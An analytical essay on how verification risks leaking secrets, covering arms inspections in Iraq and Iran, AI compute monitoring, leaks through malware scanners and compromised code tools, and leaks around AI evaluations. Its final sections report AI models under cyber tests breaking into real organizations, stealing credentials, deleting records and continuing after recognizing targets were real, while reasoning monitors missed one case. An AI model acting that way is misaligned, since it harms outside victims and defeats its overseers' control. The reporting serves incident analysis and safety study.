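A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off by telling A only whether B is complying. This works only if B trusts the inspector to keep everything else secret, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that its inspectors would.

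After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) went to Iraq to confirm that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them. The United States invaded in 2003, largely because it believed Iraq was still hiding such weapons. But Iraq had none and had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

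Coe and Vaynman draw on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz to explain why Iraq resisted inspections that could have cleared it. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors wanted to search them, but a search would reveal how his guards protected him. The office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. Almost all of the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

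Coe and Vaynman state as fact that the CIA penetrated inspection teams, but they are more cautious about what it gained. They write that the CIA "reportedly" used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters, and that the United States "reportedly" obtained information through UNSCOM that it was not supposed to have.

American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it had weapons to hide, though some intelligence analysts suggested that the regime might fear for its own safety. From outside, the two motives look the same. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The recordings support the claim about inspections, but the claim about war depends on Washington believing the inspectors and wanting only disarmament from Iraq.

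Iran now makes similar accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, made the unproven allegation that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had passed information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026).

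Iran's foreign ministry complains more narrowly that IAEA reports repeatedly reach Western media before their official release. Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman as calling this an intentional flaw in how the agency is run. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) shows that reports do get out, since it quotes a confidential one on the day the IAEA sent it to member states. But any government that received it could have passed it on. The disclosure does not show that the IAEA was the source, or that anyone gave Iran's attackers information they could use.

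The same confidential report describes a letter in which Iran stressed the confidentiality of the agency's work. Iran also worried about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. The IAEA replied by encouraging "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, and said it could resume work at short notice. In October, Grossi told the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. These replies concern access and do not address the accusation of leaking.

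Neither side has moved much. PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reports that in August Eslami ruled out visits to the bombed sites until a procedure for wartime inspections was approved. On November 19, Iran's ambassador to the agency said that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that on the same day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", and that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

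The IAEA cannot account for about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Its guidelines call for checking such material every month.

Iran fears that information about its sites could help an attacker. That fear is reasonable because its sites have been bombed, whether or not any of the attackers' information came from inspectors. But a country hiding uranium would claim the same fear. The 2015 nuclear deal partly avoided this problem by giving inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defended that gap, arguing that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future war and that Iran might never have agreed to such access.

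### Technologies that are hard to inspect

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, use two factors to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A missile silo has no civilian purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across.

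| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology: almost no agreements, and none with strong checks |

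Nuclear inspections are intrusive but reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces, which helps explain why so many states accept them. They can still help an enemy find the nuclear sites themselves, as Iran fears.

This approach also gives a different explanation for SALT I. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so even a clear satellite photograph might not show which was which. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the two were easier to tell apart. Satellites improved at about the same time, and both changes may have contributed to the agreement.

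Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, and both armies and businesses use AI for many purposes, so AI looks like a poor candidate for arms control. Daley thinks the computers used to train it are a more promising target. Thousands of advanced chips need buildings, power and cooling that outsiders can see. But the same chips may run commercial products one day and intelligence analysis the next. A monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

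### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop developing AI, and each would get early warning of what the other was doing. Both might want that warning if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to join.

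Daley argues that better analysis could make such an agreement harder to reach. The AI systems that help a monitor spot an undeclared run can also extract more secrets from the data it receives. The monitored country fears this and hands over less data, so the other side becomes less sure that it is complying and asks for more access. That request makes the monitored country more worried about spying, so it shares even less.

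Domestic opponents of an agreement can speed up the cycle. During the test-ban debates, scientists knew that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would muffle its seismic signal. How much this would help a cheat depended on the geology, the difficulty of the digging and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed the conditions that most favored the cheat and concluded that the ban was unverifiable. Daley expects similar arguments about hidden training runs. Some will expose real weaknesses, and others will be attempts to kill the agreement.

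Optimists reply that remote and automated monitoring intrudes less than human inspectors do. Satellites and sensors can show that a data center is busy without anyone entering it, and software could check its records and report only violations. Daley accepts this but says that the optimists leave out what a rival can infer from the records. The historical record partly supports the optimists. Satellites replaced inspectors in SALT I, and a scanner that measured only what was necessary helped make the 1987 treaty acceptable.

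In Coe and Vaynman's model, if AI helps A detect cheating from satellite images and other intelligence it already collects, τc rises and B may not have to open up at all. If AI mainly helps A extract military secrets from the data B provides under the agreement, X rises and a deal becomes harder. But B loses less by opening up if AI lets A learn its secrets from public and stolen information anyway. Daley's cycle is therefore possible but not inevitable, and no agreement on AI computing has yet tested it.

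Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system itself should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. An inspector's promise to ignore unrelated information would not be enough. Engineers have proposed several designs with this aim, but none has been proven against a hostile state. Even a perfect filter would not stop a rival's intelligence services from using other sources.

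Daley also proposes that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, so they can agree on what each method detects and leaks. An international group of scientists set a precedent by developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before there was a comprehensive test-ban treaty. Their work took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

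## Reported leaks through file scanners, code scanners and source-code reviews

Some of the best-documented leaks have come from everyday file scanning. An office worker who is unsure about an email attachment can upload it to a scanning service in seconds, often without knowing who else will receive it, whereas states negotiate for years over what an inspector may see.

### Services that share what they receive

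VirusTotal exists partly to share the files people upload. Ducklin explains in *Google Virus Total leaks list of spooky email addresses* that any security company whose product takes part in the scanning can download new submissions, whether or not its own product flagged them. An antivirus company that missed a new virus needs a copy to recognize it next time. Paying customers can also get the files, and ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* points out that these customers may be anywhere in the world.

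Ducklin recounts that the samples early antivirus researchers sent each other were mostly programs, which rarely contained anything personal. The first Microsoft Word virus appeared in 1995, and since then much malware has traveled inside documents that consist mainly of somebody's private data. Removing the data before sharing the file seldom works. Some malware stores parts of itself in the text that a cleaning tool would overwrite, so the cleaned sample stops working or behaves differently. And nobody has a reliable way to find all the personal information in a complicated file.

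VirusTotal leaked its own customer list this way on June 29, 2023, when an employee uploaded the list to the scanning service by mistake, according to the company's *Apology and Update on Recent Accidental Data Exposure* (2023). To catch attacks aimed at them, many customers have standing searches that alert them when a new upload contains their company's web domain. The list set off these alerts, the customers complained, and VirusTotal removed it within an hour. Anyone with a standing search for another company's domain would presumably have been alerted to the list too.

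According to Ducklin, the list held about 5,600 names with email addresses and employers, including staff of the NSA, the FBI and US Cyber Command. VirusTotal stressed that only its partners and paying customers could have downloaded it. But the German magazine *Der Spiegel* soon described who was on it, so its contents evidently reached people outside that group.

Several security companies have looked for other people's confidential files on such services. From August 12 to 15, 2019, the threat intelligence company Cyjax watched three free sandboxes, which open a suspicious file in isolation and report what it does. All three published their users' submissions. Cyjax looked only at PDF files and emails that the sandboxes had not marked as malicious. It collected just over 200 invoices and purchase orders, and 30 CVs and professional certificates, two of them with a copy of a passport. It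 also found a request for military aircraft from US Central Command, with the travelers' names, the reason for the trip and a date that had not yet passed.

One software company appeared to be submitting every purchase order it received. Its clients, which included schools and courts, had not submitted anything themselves, but Cyjax could tell from the orders who used the software and who was responsible for buying it. A fraudster could use those details to send a convincing fake invoice.

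Checking a link can expose more than checking a file. Google Drive and WeTransfer let people share a folder through a link that is too long to guess, and often nothing else protects the folder. Cyjax also watched a link scanner that published its results by default, so anyone could open a folder once somebody had checked its link. One link led to the names and addresses of more than 200 students at an American high school.

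This happened on a larger scale in April 2025, when Microsoft Defender XDR, a security product, wrongly flagged links to documents in Adobe's cloud as malicious. Users then sent more than a thousand of the links to ANY.RUN, a sandbox, to check them, and results on its free plan were public. ANY.RUN counted more than 1,700 exposed documents. Pandagle (2025) reports that over a hundred companies were affected, while BornCity reports hundreds. ANY.RUN made the analyses private, but users kept uploading confidential documents.

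Some organizations upload files without anyone choosing each one. In March 2022 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned that organizations were sending suspicious or quarantined email attachments to VirusTotal automatically or semi-automatically. According to ThreatDown, the attachments included the BSI's own security warnings, marked for restricted circulation. ThreatDown's writer searched VirusTotal for "invoice.pdf", got about 17,700 results, and judged that most should not have been there.

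Claims Journal reported in 2019 that the Israeli company Otorio had found thousands of files on VirusTotal from drug, car, food and other manufacturers, including factory blueprints. Otorio's chief executive said the files would have been enough to plan an attack on a production floor. Otorio sells security for industrial systems, so it had an interest in raising alarm, and it found no document that attackers had used. VirusTotal replied that it screens its customers, cuts off those who misuse the data and removes files uploaded by mistake. It also warns users, in capital letters in its terms of service, to upload only what they are willing to share publicly.

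Even a security test can leak through a scanner. *Spotting the Red Team on VirusTotal!* (Mertens, 2021) describes a malicious document that apparently came from a "red team", specialists whom an organization hires to attack it as a test. The document contained the testing company's web domain and details of the client's internal systems, which the testers seem to have already explored. Anyone with access to the file could learn what the testers had found out about the client.

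These findings show that confidential files regularly reach scanning services, but not what share of submissions they make up. Cyjax did not count all the files the sandboxes received, so its 200 invoices could be one submission in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The findings also come from people who went looking for sensitive files, and don't show how often people with worse intentions do the same.

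Claims about such leaks can also be exaggerated. In 2017 the security firm DirectDefense accused a competitor, Carbon Black, of running "the world's largest pay-for-play data exfiltration botnet". Its evidence was that Carbon Black's product Cb Response could send customers' suspicious files to VirusTotal, where paying users could download them. Carbon Black answered that the feature was off by default and that it warned customers about the privacy risk. Krebs on Security criticized reporters for repeating the accusation without checking it, and noted that DirectDefense had not contacted Carbon Black before publishing. Security specialist Adrian Sanabria pointed out that dozens of other companies offered the same feature, and some sent files without telling the customer.

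The correction refuted the claim that Carbon Black's product had a special flaw, but the underlying risk remained. Sanabria's point suggests that this risk was wider than DirectDefense had said. Krebs had also seen whole email threads and apparently sensitive documents on VirusTotal, which people had submitted along with the attached malware.

### Hash lookups and private scans

Mertens advises treating any uploaded file as "lost" and searching by hash instead. Another reason not to upload is that attackers watch VirusTotal for their own malware and can learn from an upload that someone has found it.

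Checking a file's hash works well against malware that criminals send to thousands of people, since somebody else has probably submitted the same file. It is nearly useless for the files that most need protection. A contract that exists only in two law offices will have no match, whether it is clean or infected, and neither will malware written for a single victim. The user must then still choose between uploading the file and doing without the scan.

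ThreatDown warns that VirusTotal may miss malware made for one target, so a clean result does not mean an attachment is safe to open. Someone who uploads a contract can therefore give up its confidentiality and still get a clean result for a malicious file.

A hash also reveals a little, because anyone with a copy of a commercial program can recognize its hash. Lesley Carhart, who led a team that responds to security incidents, told Krebs that an attacker who could identify one organization's submissions, even only as hashes, could learn which operating systems and software it used. That would help the attacker choose an attack. A company that automatically looks up every new file on its computers discloses something close to an inventory of them, though a single lookup discloses hardly anything.

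VirusTotal's paid private service usually deletes files after 24 hours. Customers still get sandboxes, matching against known patterns and a search for similar files, but not the antivirus products' verdicts, which are the main reason most people use VirusTotal. The omission is hard to avoid because antivirus companies take part to receive new samples, and the private service gives them none.

Private scanning can also leave other organizations exposed to a new virus if the company that finds it tells nobody. VirusTotal therefore asks customers to upload a file to the public service once a private scan clearly suggests that it is malicious. This is easy to do with a program, but uploading an infected contract would expose the text that the private scan was meant to keep confidential. By default, every colleague with access to the private service can also see the analysis.

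### Checking tools that attackers compromised

Software companies usually scan their own code in a build pipeline, an automated process that runs whenever a programmer changes the code. The pipeline fetches the code, tests it, packages it and often publishes the result. To do this without a person typing in passwords, it holds credentials for the private code, the cloud servers and the sites where customers download the product.

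A scanner in the pipeline often runs on the same temporary computer as the other steps. Any program running there may be able to read the credentials, even if it doesn't need them. Whoever controls the scanner can then control much of what the company owns online.

An early large leak came through Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its automated tests cover. Its customers' pipelines downloaded a small script that sent the test results to Codecov. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reports that an intruder repeatedly altered this script from January 31 to April 1, 2021, making the altered version available to customers during 108 separate periods. The altered script sent the pipeline's credentials to a server outside Codecov, exposing any service, data or code that those credentials opened.

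The tampering lasted two months because the script looked correct and nobody had a reason to check it. Codecov had published the genuine script's hash, and on April 1 a customer noticed that the downloaded script's hash was different. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) concedes that the company had never properly explained how to compare the two. The intruder had got in with a key that Codecov had accidentally left in other software it released to the public.

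Codecov told customers about the problem on April 15, two weeks after learning of it. CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives the same dates. By the end of April, Codecov could show some customers the names of credentials it knew had been stolen, but it said the list was incomplete. Codecov did not say in either of its accounts how many customers lost anything.

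In the CodeRabbit case, by contrast, the known intruder was a researcher. CodeRabbit uses AI to review proposed changes to a program, and customers give it permission to read and change their code. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025), a researcher at Kudelski Security, describes gaining control of CodeRabbit's server by submitting code for review. The server held the key CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub, where many companies store their software. With that key, an attacker could have copied customers' private code or replaced their published downloads with malware.

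More than 80,000 GitHub accounts had installed CodeRabbit. Amiet's subtitle mentions access to one million repositories (stored projects), which is CodeRabbit's own figure for all the projects it reviews. Amiet notes that some of them are probably on other sites, which the GitHub key would not open. He looked at only a few accounts, so that he could confirm the access worked without disrupting the service.

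Kudelski reported the flaw on January 24, 2025. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that the company switched off the faulty component within an hour and replaced its keys within three. The component, one of dozens of outside tools that CodeRabbit runs on customers' code, had been running without the usual isolation. CodeRabbit does not say for how long. Its statement first says that no customer data was accessed, but later says only that an investigation found no evidence of access.

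A careless upload to VirusTotal mainly harms the people whose data are in the file, but one customer's hostile submission to a service like CodeRabbit can endanger all the other customers. An AI evaluator that tested several companies' models on one computer would create the same risk if one of the models could attack that computer.

### How far the Trivy compromise spread

The attack on the security scanner Trivy in March 2026 is the best-documented case in which criminals used a checking tool to steal from its users. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, traces the attack to credentials stolen in late February. The company replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some, and the attackers used those to publish corrupted versions on March 19. The corrupted scanner was available for about three hours and twenty minutes, and one of the scripts that run it automatically was compromised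 for about twelve hours. The attackers released more corrupted copies on March 22.

Many pipelines select a tool by its version label, and the attackers had moved 76 of one script's 77 labels to their own code. A company that deliberately stayed on an old, trusted version could therefore receive the attackers' code instead. Aqua tells users to treat every secret an affected pipeline could reach as stolen.

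One victim was the European Commission, which had received the corrupted Trivy through its normal software updates. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, has "high confidence" that the attackers used it to obtain a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account on March 19. It bases this on the timing, the kind of credentials taken and the presence of the corrupted version. The Commission's security staff saw the first alerts five days later. By then the attackers had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to websites of up to 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies. A criminal group published all of the data on March 28. CERT-EU confirmed that it included names, usernames and email addresses, and warned that some automatic replies might contain messages that members of the public had sent.

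The attack also spread to LiteLLM, a widely used library for connecting programs to AI models, because its build pipeline automatically installed the corrupted Trivy. This let the attackers publish two corrupted versions of LiteLLM. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that these versions were available for only 40 minutes but exposed credentials including cloud keys and keys for AI services.

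Estimates of the total damage measure different things. CyberScoop's *Experts warn of a ‘loud and aggressive’ extortion wave following Trivy hack* quotes an estimate the security company Mandiant gave while the attack was still spreading. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, gives later figures for all the attacks investigators attribute to the group TeamPCP, including those on other software.

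| Estimate | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, March 2026 | Cloud software environments affected by the Trivy campaign | Over 1,000 |
| CloudSEK, August 2026 | Organizations that the LiteLLM compromise may have exposed | About 2,500 |
| Investigators, August 2026 | Organizations potentially compromised by TeamPCP | More than 1,000 |
| Investigators, August 2026 | Credentials exposed by TeamPCP | More than 500,000 |

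The CloudSEK figure is the weakest because the company reconstructed who might have been exposed and says its numbers need independent verification. SC Media nevertheless described the organizations as "impacted" in its headline. An exposed organization may have lost nothing if the attackers never used its keys or it replaced them in time. None of the estimates includes the number of Trivy scans that ran safely in the same period, so they cannot show how risky an average scan is.

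On August 26, 2026, Australian police charged two men over the attacks. Charlie Eriksen, a malware researcher, told Otto that the arrests were a relief, but that "there will be another TeamPCP" because the conditions that produced the group had not changed.

### Running the scanner locally

A company can avoid uploading files by running a scanner on its own computers. It then loses the combined opinion of dozens of antivirus products, and somebody has to maintain the scanner. The company also has to trust the program more than it may expect. Codecov considered customers who hosted its whole service themselves very unlikely to be affected, because their pipelines would normally take the script from their own copy of the service. But Trivy already ran inside its users' pipelines, and the corrupted program sent their credentials to the attackers even though the users had not sent them to a scanning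 service.

Local scanning therefore needs further restrictions. Aqua and CERT-EU advise users to "pin" the automation scripts, which means requesting an exact version by its hash instead of by a label that someone can move. A pinned script cannot change without the user's knowledge, but it also doesn't receive security fixes until someone chooses a new version, and that person has to judge whether it is safe.

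Waiting can help with that judgment. Aqua's paid product contains its own copy of Trivy, which deliberately lags behind the free one and takes in new code only after a security review. Aqua says the corrupted release never reached the paid product. However, customers also wait longer for improvements, and the method depends on someone else discovering the problem first, so if everyone waited a week, an attack might go unnoticed for a week longer.

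CERT-EU also recommends giving pipelines as few permissions as possible and watching them for unexpected connections. This limits the damage even if the scanner is compromised. A scanner that looks for flaws in source code can usually run on a computer with no cloud keys or internet access. Setting this up takes work, and some scans need credentials, such as scans of what is running in a company's cloud account.

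### Reading the source code under supervision

Even with these precautions, users have to trust the company that makes the scanner. On March 15, 2022, Germany's BSI warned against using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In its published answers about the warning, the BSI explains that antivirus software has deep access to the computers it runs on, so trust in the manufacturer's reliability and its ability to protect itself is decisive. This reasoning applies whether or not the software has ever leaked anything.

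A government that distrusts a foreign manufacturer can ask to read a program's source code before buying the program. An official who searches the code for a deliberate back door may also find accidental flaws, and does not have to report them. If other countries' ministries use the same program, each unreported flaw is a possible way into their computers.

The manufacturer usually compromises by showing the code in a supervised reading room, on its own offline computers, and not letting visitors take copies. This protects the code as a whole, since nobody can memorize millions of lines, but it does much less to protect an individual flaw, which a skilled reader can remember and describe in a few sentences.

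This arrangement restricts the reviewers, who may have to work without their own analysis tools and under a time limit, while the manufacturer can see which files they open and infer what worries them. They also need some assurance that the code they are shown is the code in the product. The best check is to build the program from the code they have read and compare its hash with that of the version on sale. This works only if building the same code twice produces identical files. For many programs it doesn't, because the build process adds details such as the time.

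A review also covers only the version that the reviewers saw, and antivirus software may change several times a day. Even if a review in a reading room had shown the European Commission that Trivy was sound in February 2026, the corrupted version would still have arrived with the updates in March.

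## Reported leaks around AI model evaluations

Leaks around AI evaluations are much less well documented than leaks through file and code scanners. The reported cases differ mainly in whether the loss fell on the company that built the model, the evaluator who wrote the test, or an organization that had no part in either.

### Models that reached people without permission

The best-known leak of a model's weights came from research access. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a language model it had not released to the public, to outside researchers it had approved. Someone soon posted a complete copy on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

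*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defense institute RUSI, classes this as accidental exposure and attributes it to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta didn't intend the leak, but whoever posted the model on BitTorrent did so deliberately. Meta could use its approval process to decide who got the first copies, but not to control what happened to them afterwards.

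The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about audits, because Meta was supporting research in general and had not hired anyone to check the model. The case is also old, and most outside evaluators today never hold the weights, so they could not leak a model this way. That would change if companies gave them copies for deeper tests.

In April 2026, unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though they did not obtain a copy of the model. Anthropic had decided that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, so it offered access to a few dozen organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to help them secure their own systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic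 announced the plan.

Anthropic confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

The other details come from an anonymous source, who told Bloomberg that the group relied partly on access one member had through work for an Anthropic contractor, and could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity tasks so it wouldn't attract attention. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The demonstration is good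 evidence that the group could use Mythos, but it can't confirm how the group had used it before.

None of these accounts mentions stolen weights. The group could send prompts to Mythos and read its answers, and Anthropic could end that by closing the access, which Meta could not do once LLaMA's weights had leaked. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, therefore overstates what happened. The article also quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said that China must have breached the model already, but his only evidence was the forum group's success.

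It is also unclear whether this was a leak through an evaluation. According to a longer extract from Bloomberg's article in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the source's permissions came from contract work "evaluating Anthropic's AI models" for a company that Bloomberg does not name. But Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes Anthropic's vendors as helping with model development. Contractors who help to develop a model often evaluate it by rating its answers, which is very different from independently checking its safety. Nobody has shown that the vendor did independent safety checks. Independent evaluators face the same risk, though, since they also have to give their staff and contractors access to unreleased models.

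### Test questions in the developer's hands

When an evaluator sends questions through a company's interface, encryption protects them from eavesdroppers on the way, but the company's server has to decrypt each one before the model can process it. After one run of a 500-question test, the company may have all 500 questions in readable form, along with its model's answers. The company does not receive the evaluator's answer key, but it doesn't need one if the test checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests, because the correct response is to refuse.

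The best-known dispute over a developer's access to a test arose from OpenAI's contract to fund FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch kept almost all of the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers. In December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only then.

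In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who would see them. Epoch said it should have been more open. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that a held-out set would allow an independent check. But Epoch's lead mathematician said the group was still developing this set and had not yet verified OpenAI's score.

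Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company that can run a test privately can keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use the test to choose between versions of a model, or to find out which mathematical skills need more work. Both would raise the score without the problems entering the training data.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 percent. The drop from the 25 percent OpenAI measured in December is only weak evidence of a leak, because the two tests used different versions of the model and different selections of problems. OpenAI may also have given the earlier version more computing time.

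Epoch later clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, but would receive only the questions for about 50 of them. Withholding the solutions gives only partial protection, since a company can pay mathematicians to solve the problems. For a harder set it added in 2025, Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 problems.

A held-out set lets an evaluator compare a model's score on problems the company has seen with its score on problems the company hasn't seen. With 50 held-out problems, the comparison can detect only a large advantage. If a model can really solve a quarter of all the problems, and the 50 are as hard as the other 250, chance alone would put the two scores 13 percentage points or more apart in about one comparison in twenty. A five-point gain from seeing the problems would probably go undetected.

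Running the held-out problems on OpenAI's servers also ends their value as an independent check, because Epoch must then rely again on the company's promise not to keep or use them.

### Organizations hit by someone else's test

Some tests have harmed uninvolved organizations. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI models under test in July 2026 took a cybersecurity benchmark's solutions from Hugging Face's systems.

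OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained access to an outside organization's real systems. All three happened in exercises belonging to Irregular, the firm whose test had also led an OpenAI model to break into a real website. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access.

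Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not a reliable estimate of the risk of a test going wrong. Anthropic did not say how many of the runs actually had a connection, and its review missed some that did. Anthropic reported the omission in September, after finding a fourth incident from January.

| Model | Runs | What the outside organizations lost | What the model did when the target appeared to be real |
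|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Control over access to their systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Credentials and user data; the model also deleted records | Recognized that the target was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Credentials and access to a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
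| Internal research model | 1 | Control over access to a company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The Opus 4.7 case did the most damage, according to Anthropic's July account. The model obtained credentials for one organization's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic did not mention until September that records had been deleted.

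In the Mythos 5 case, a security company's scanner, which examines new software packages for malware, ran a malicious package that the model had put online. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Fourteen other real systems also ran the package in the roughly one hour before the public registry removed it. The danger was the same as in the CodeRabbit case, except that the hostile code came from an AI model under test.

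Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed the model's behavior, and the model backed down only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

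Anthropic used the old transcripts to test new monitors that try to detect such leaks by reading a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them, too, to classify the environment as simulated. They caught the other incidents they were tested on. A separate set of monitors, designed to block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviors.

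When Anthropic contacted the victim organizations in late July, the two it could reach had not detected anything either, although the earliest of those incidents dated from April. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator it had asked to investigate.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before this search, although Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, presents the search as how Anthropic found them. The search found no others "of similar or worse severity", but it may have found less severe ones.

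Investigating a leak can require disclosing more secrets. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can study it. Readers, including developers of other models, can learn from it how the exercise worked, so Irregular can hardly use the exercise as a secret test again.

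### Gaps in the public record

There is no public register of leaks caused by AI evaluations. The OECD's general monitor of AI incidents includes the Anthropic case. Its entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated September 1 and describes three affected organizations. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident eight days later.

Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for publicly reporting the misuse and exploitation of AI models, whether discovered in outside evaluations or in ordinary use. They illustrate their categories of risk with real cases, but warn that these are not necessarily specific to evaluations. One case involves a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, and another an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance for training models open to anyone. These two cases show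 that insiders and suppliers can expose an AI company's secrets, but not how often auditors do.

Even when companies disclose an incident, readers may have to combine several statements to understand it. OpenAI wrote that its model caused two of the 19 events in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test and that models from "another lab" caused the rest. Four weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in that test.

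OpenAI and Anthropic each describe an Irregular exercise in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website, but outsiders cannot tell whether the two companies are describing one victim or two. OpenAI does not identify the site, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name the organizations its models had accessed. There may be a good reason to withhold the names, since identifying a victim could invite further attacks.

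A company that doesn't search its old transcripts has nothing to disclose, so it may look safer than Anthropic. Misuse of an evaluator's questions would be even harder to discover than the break-ins, which left traces in other organizations' systems. The evidence of such misuse would be in the company's own records, which evaluators don't normally see.

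## Experiments on what limited access gives away

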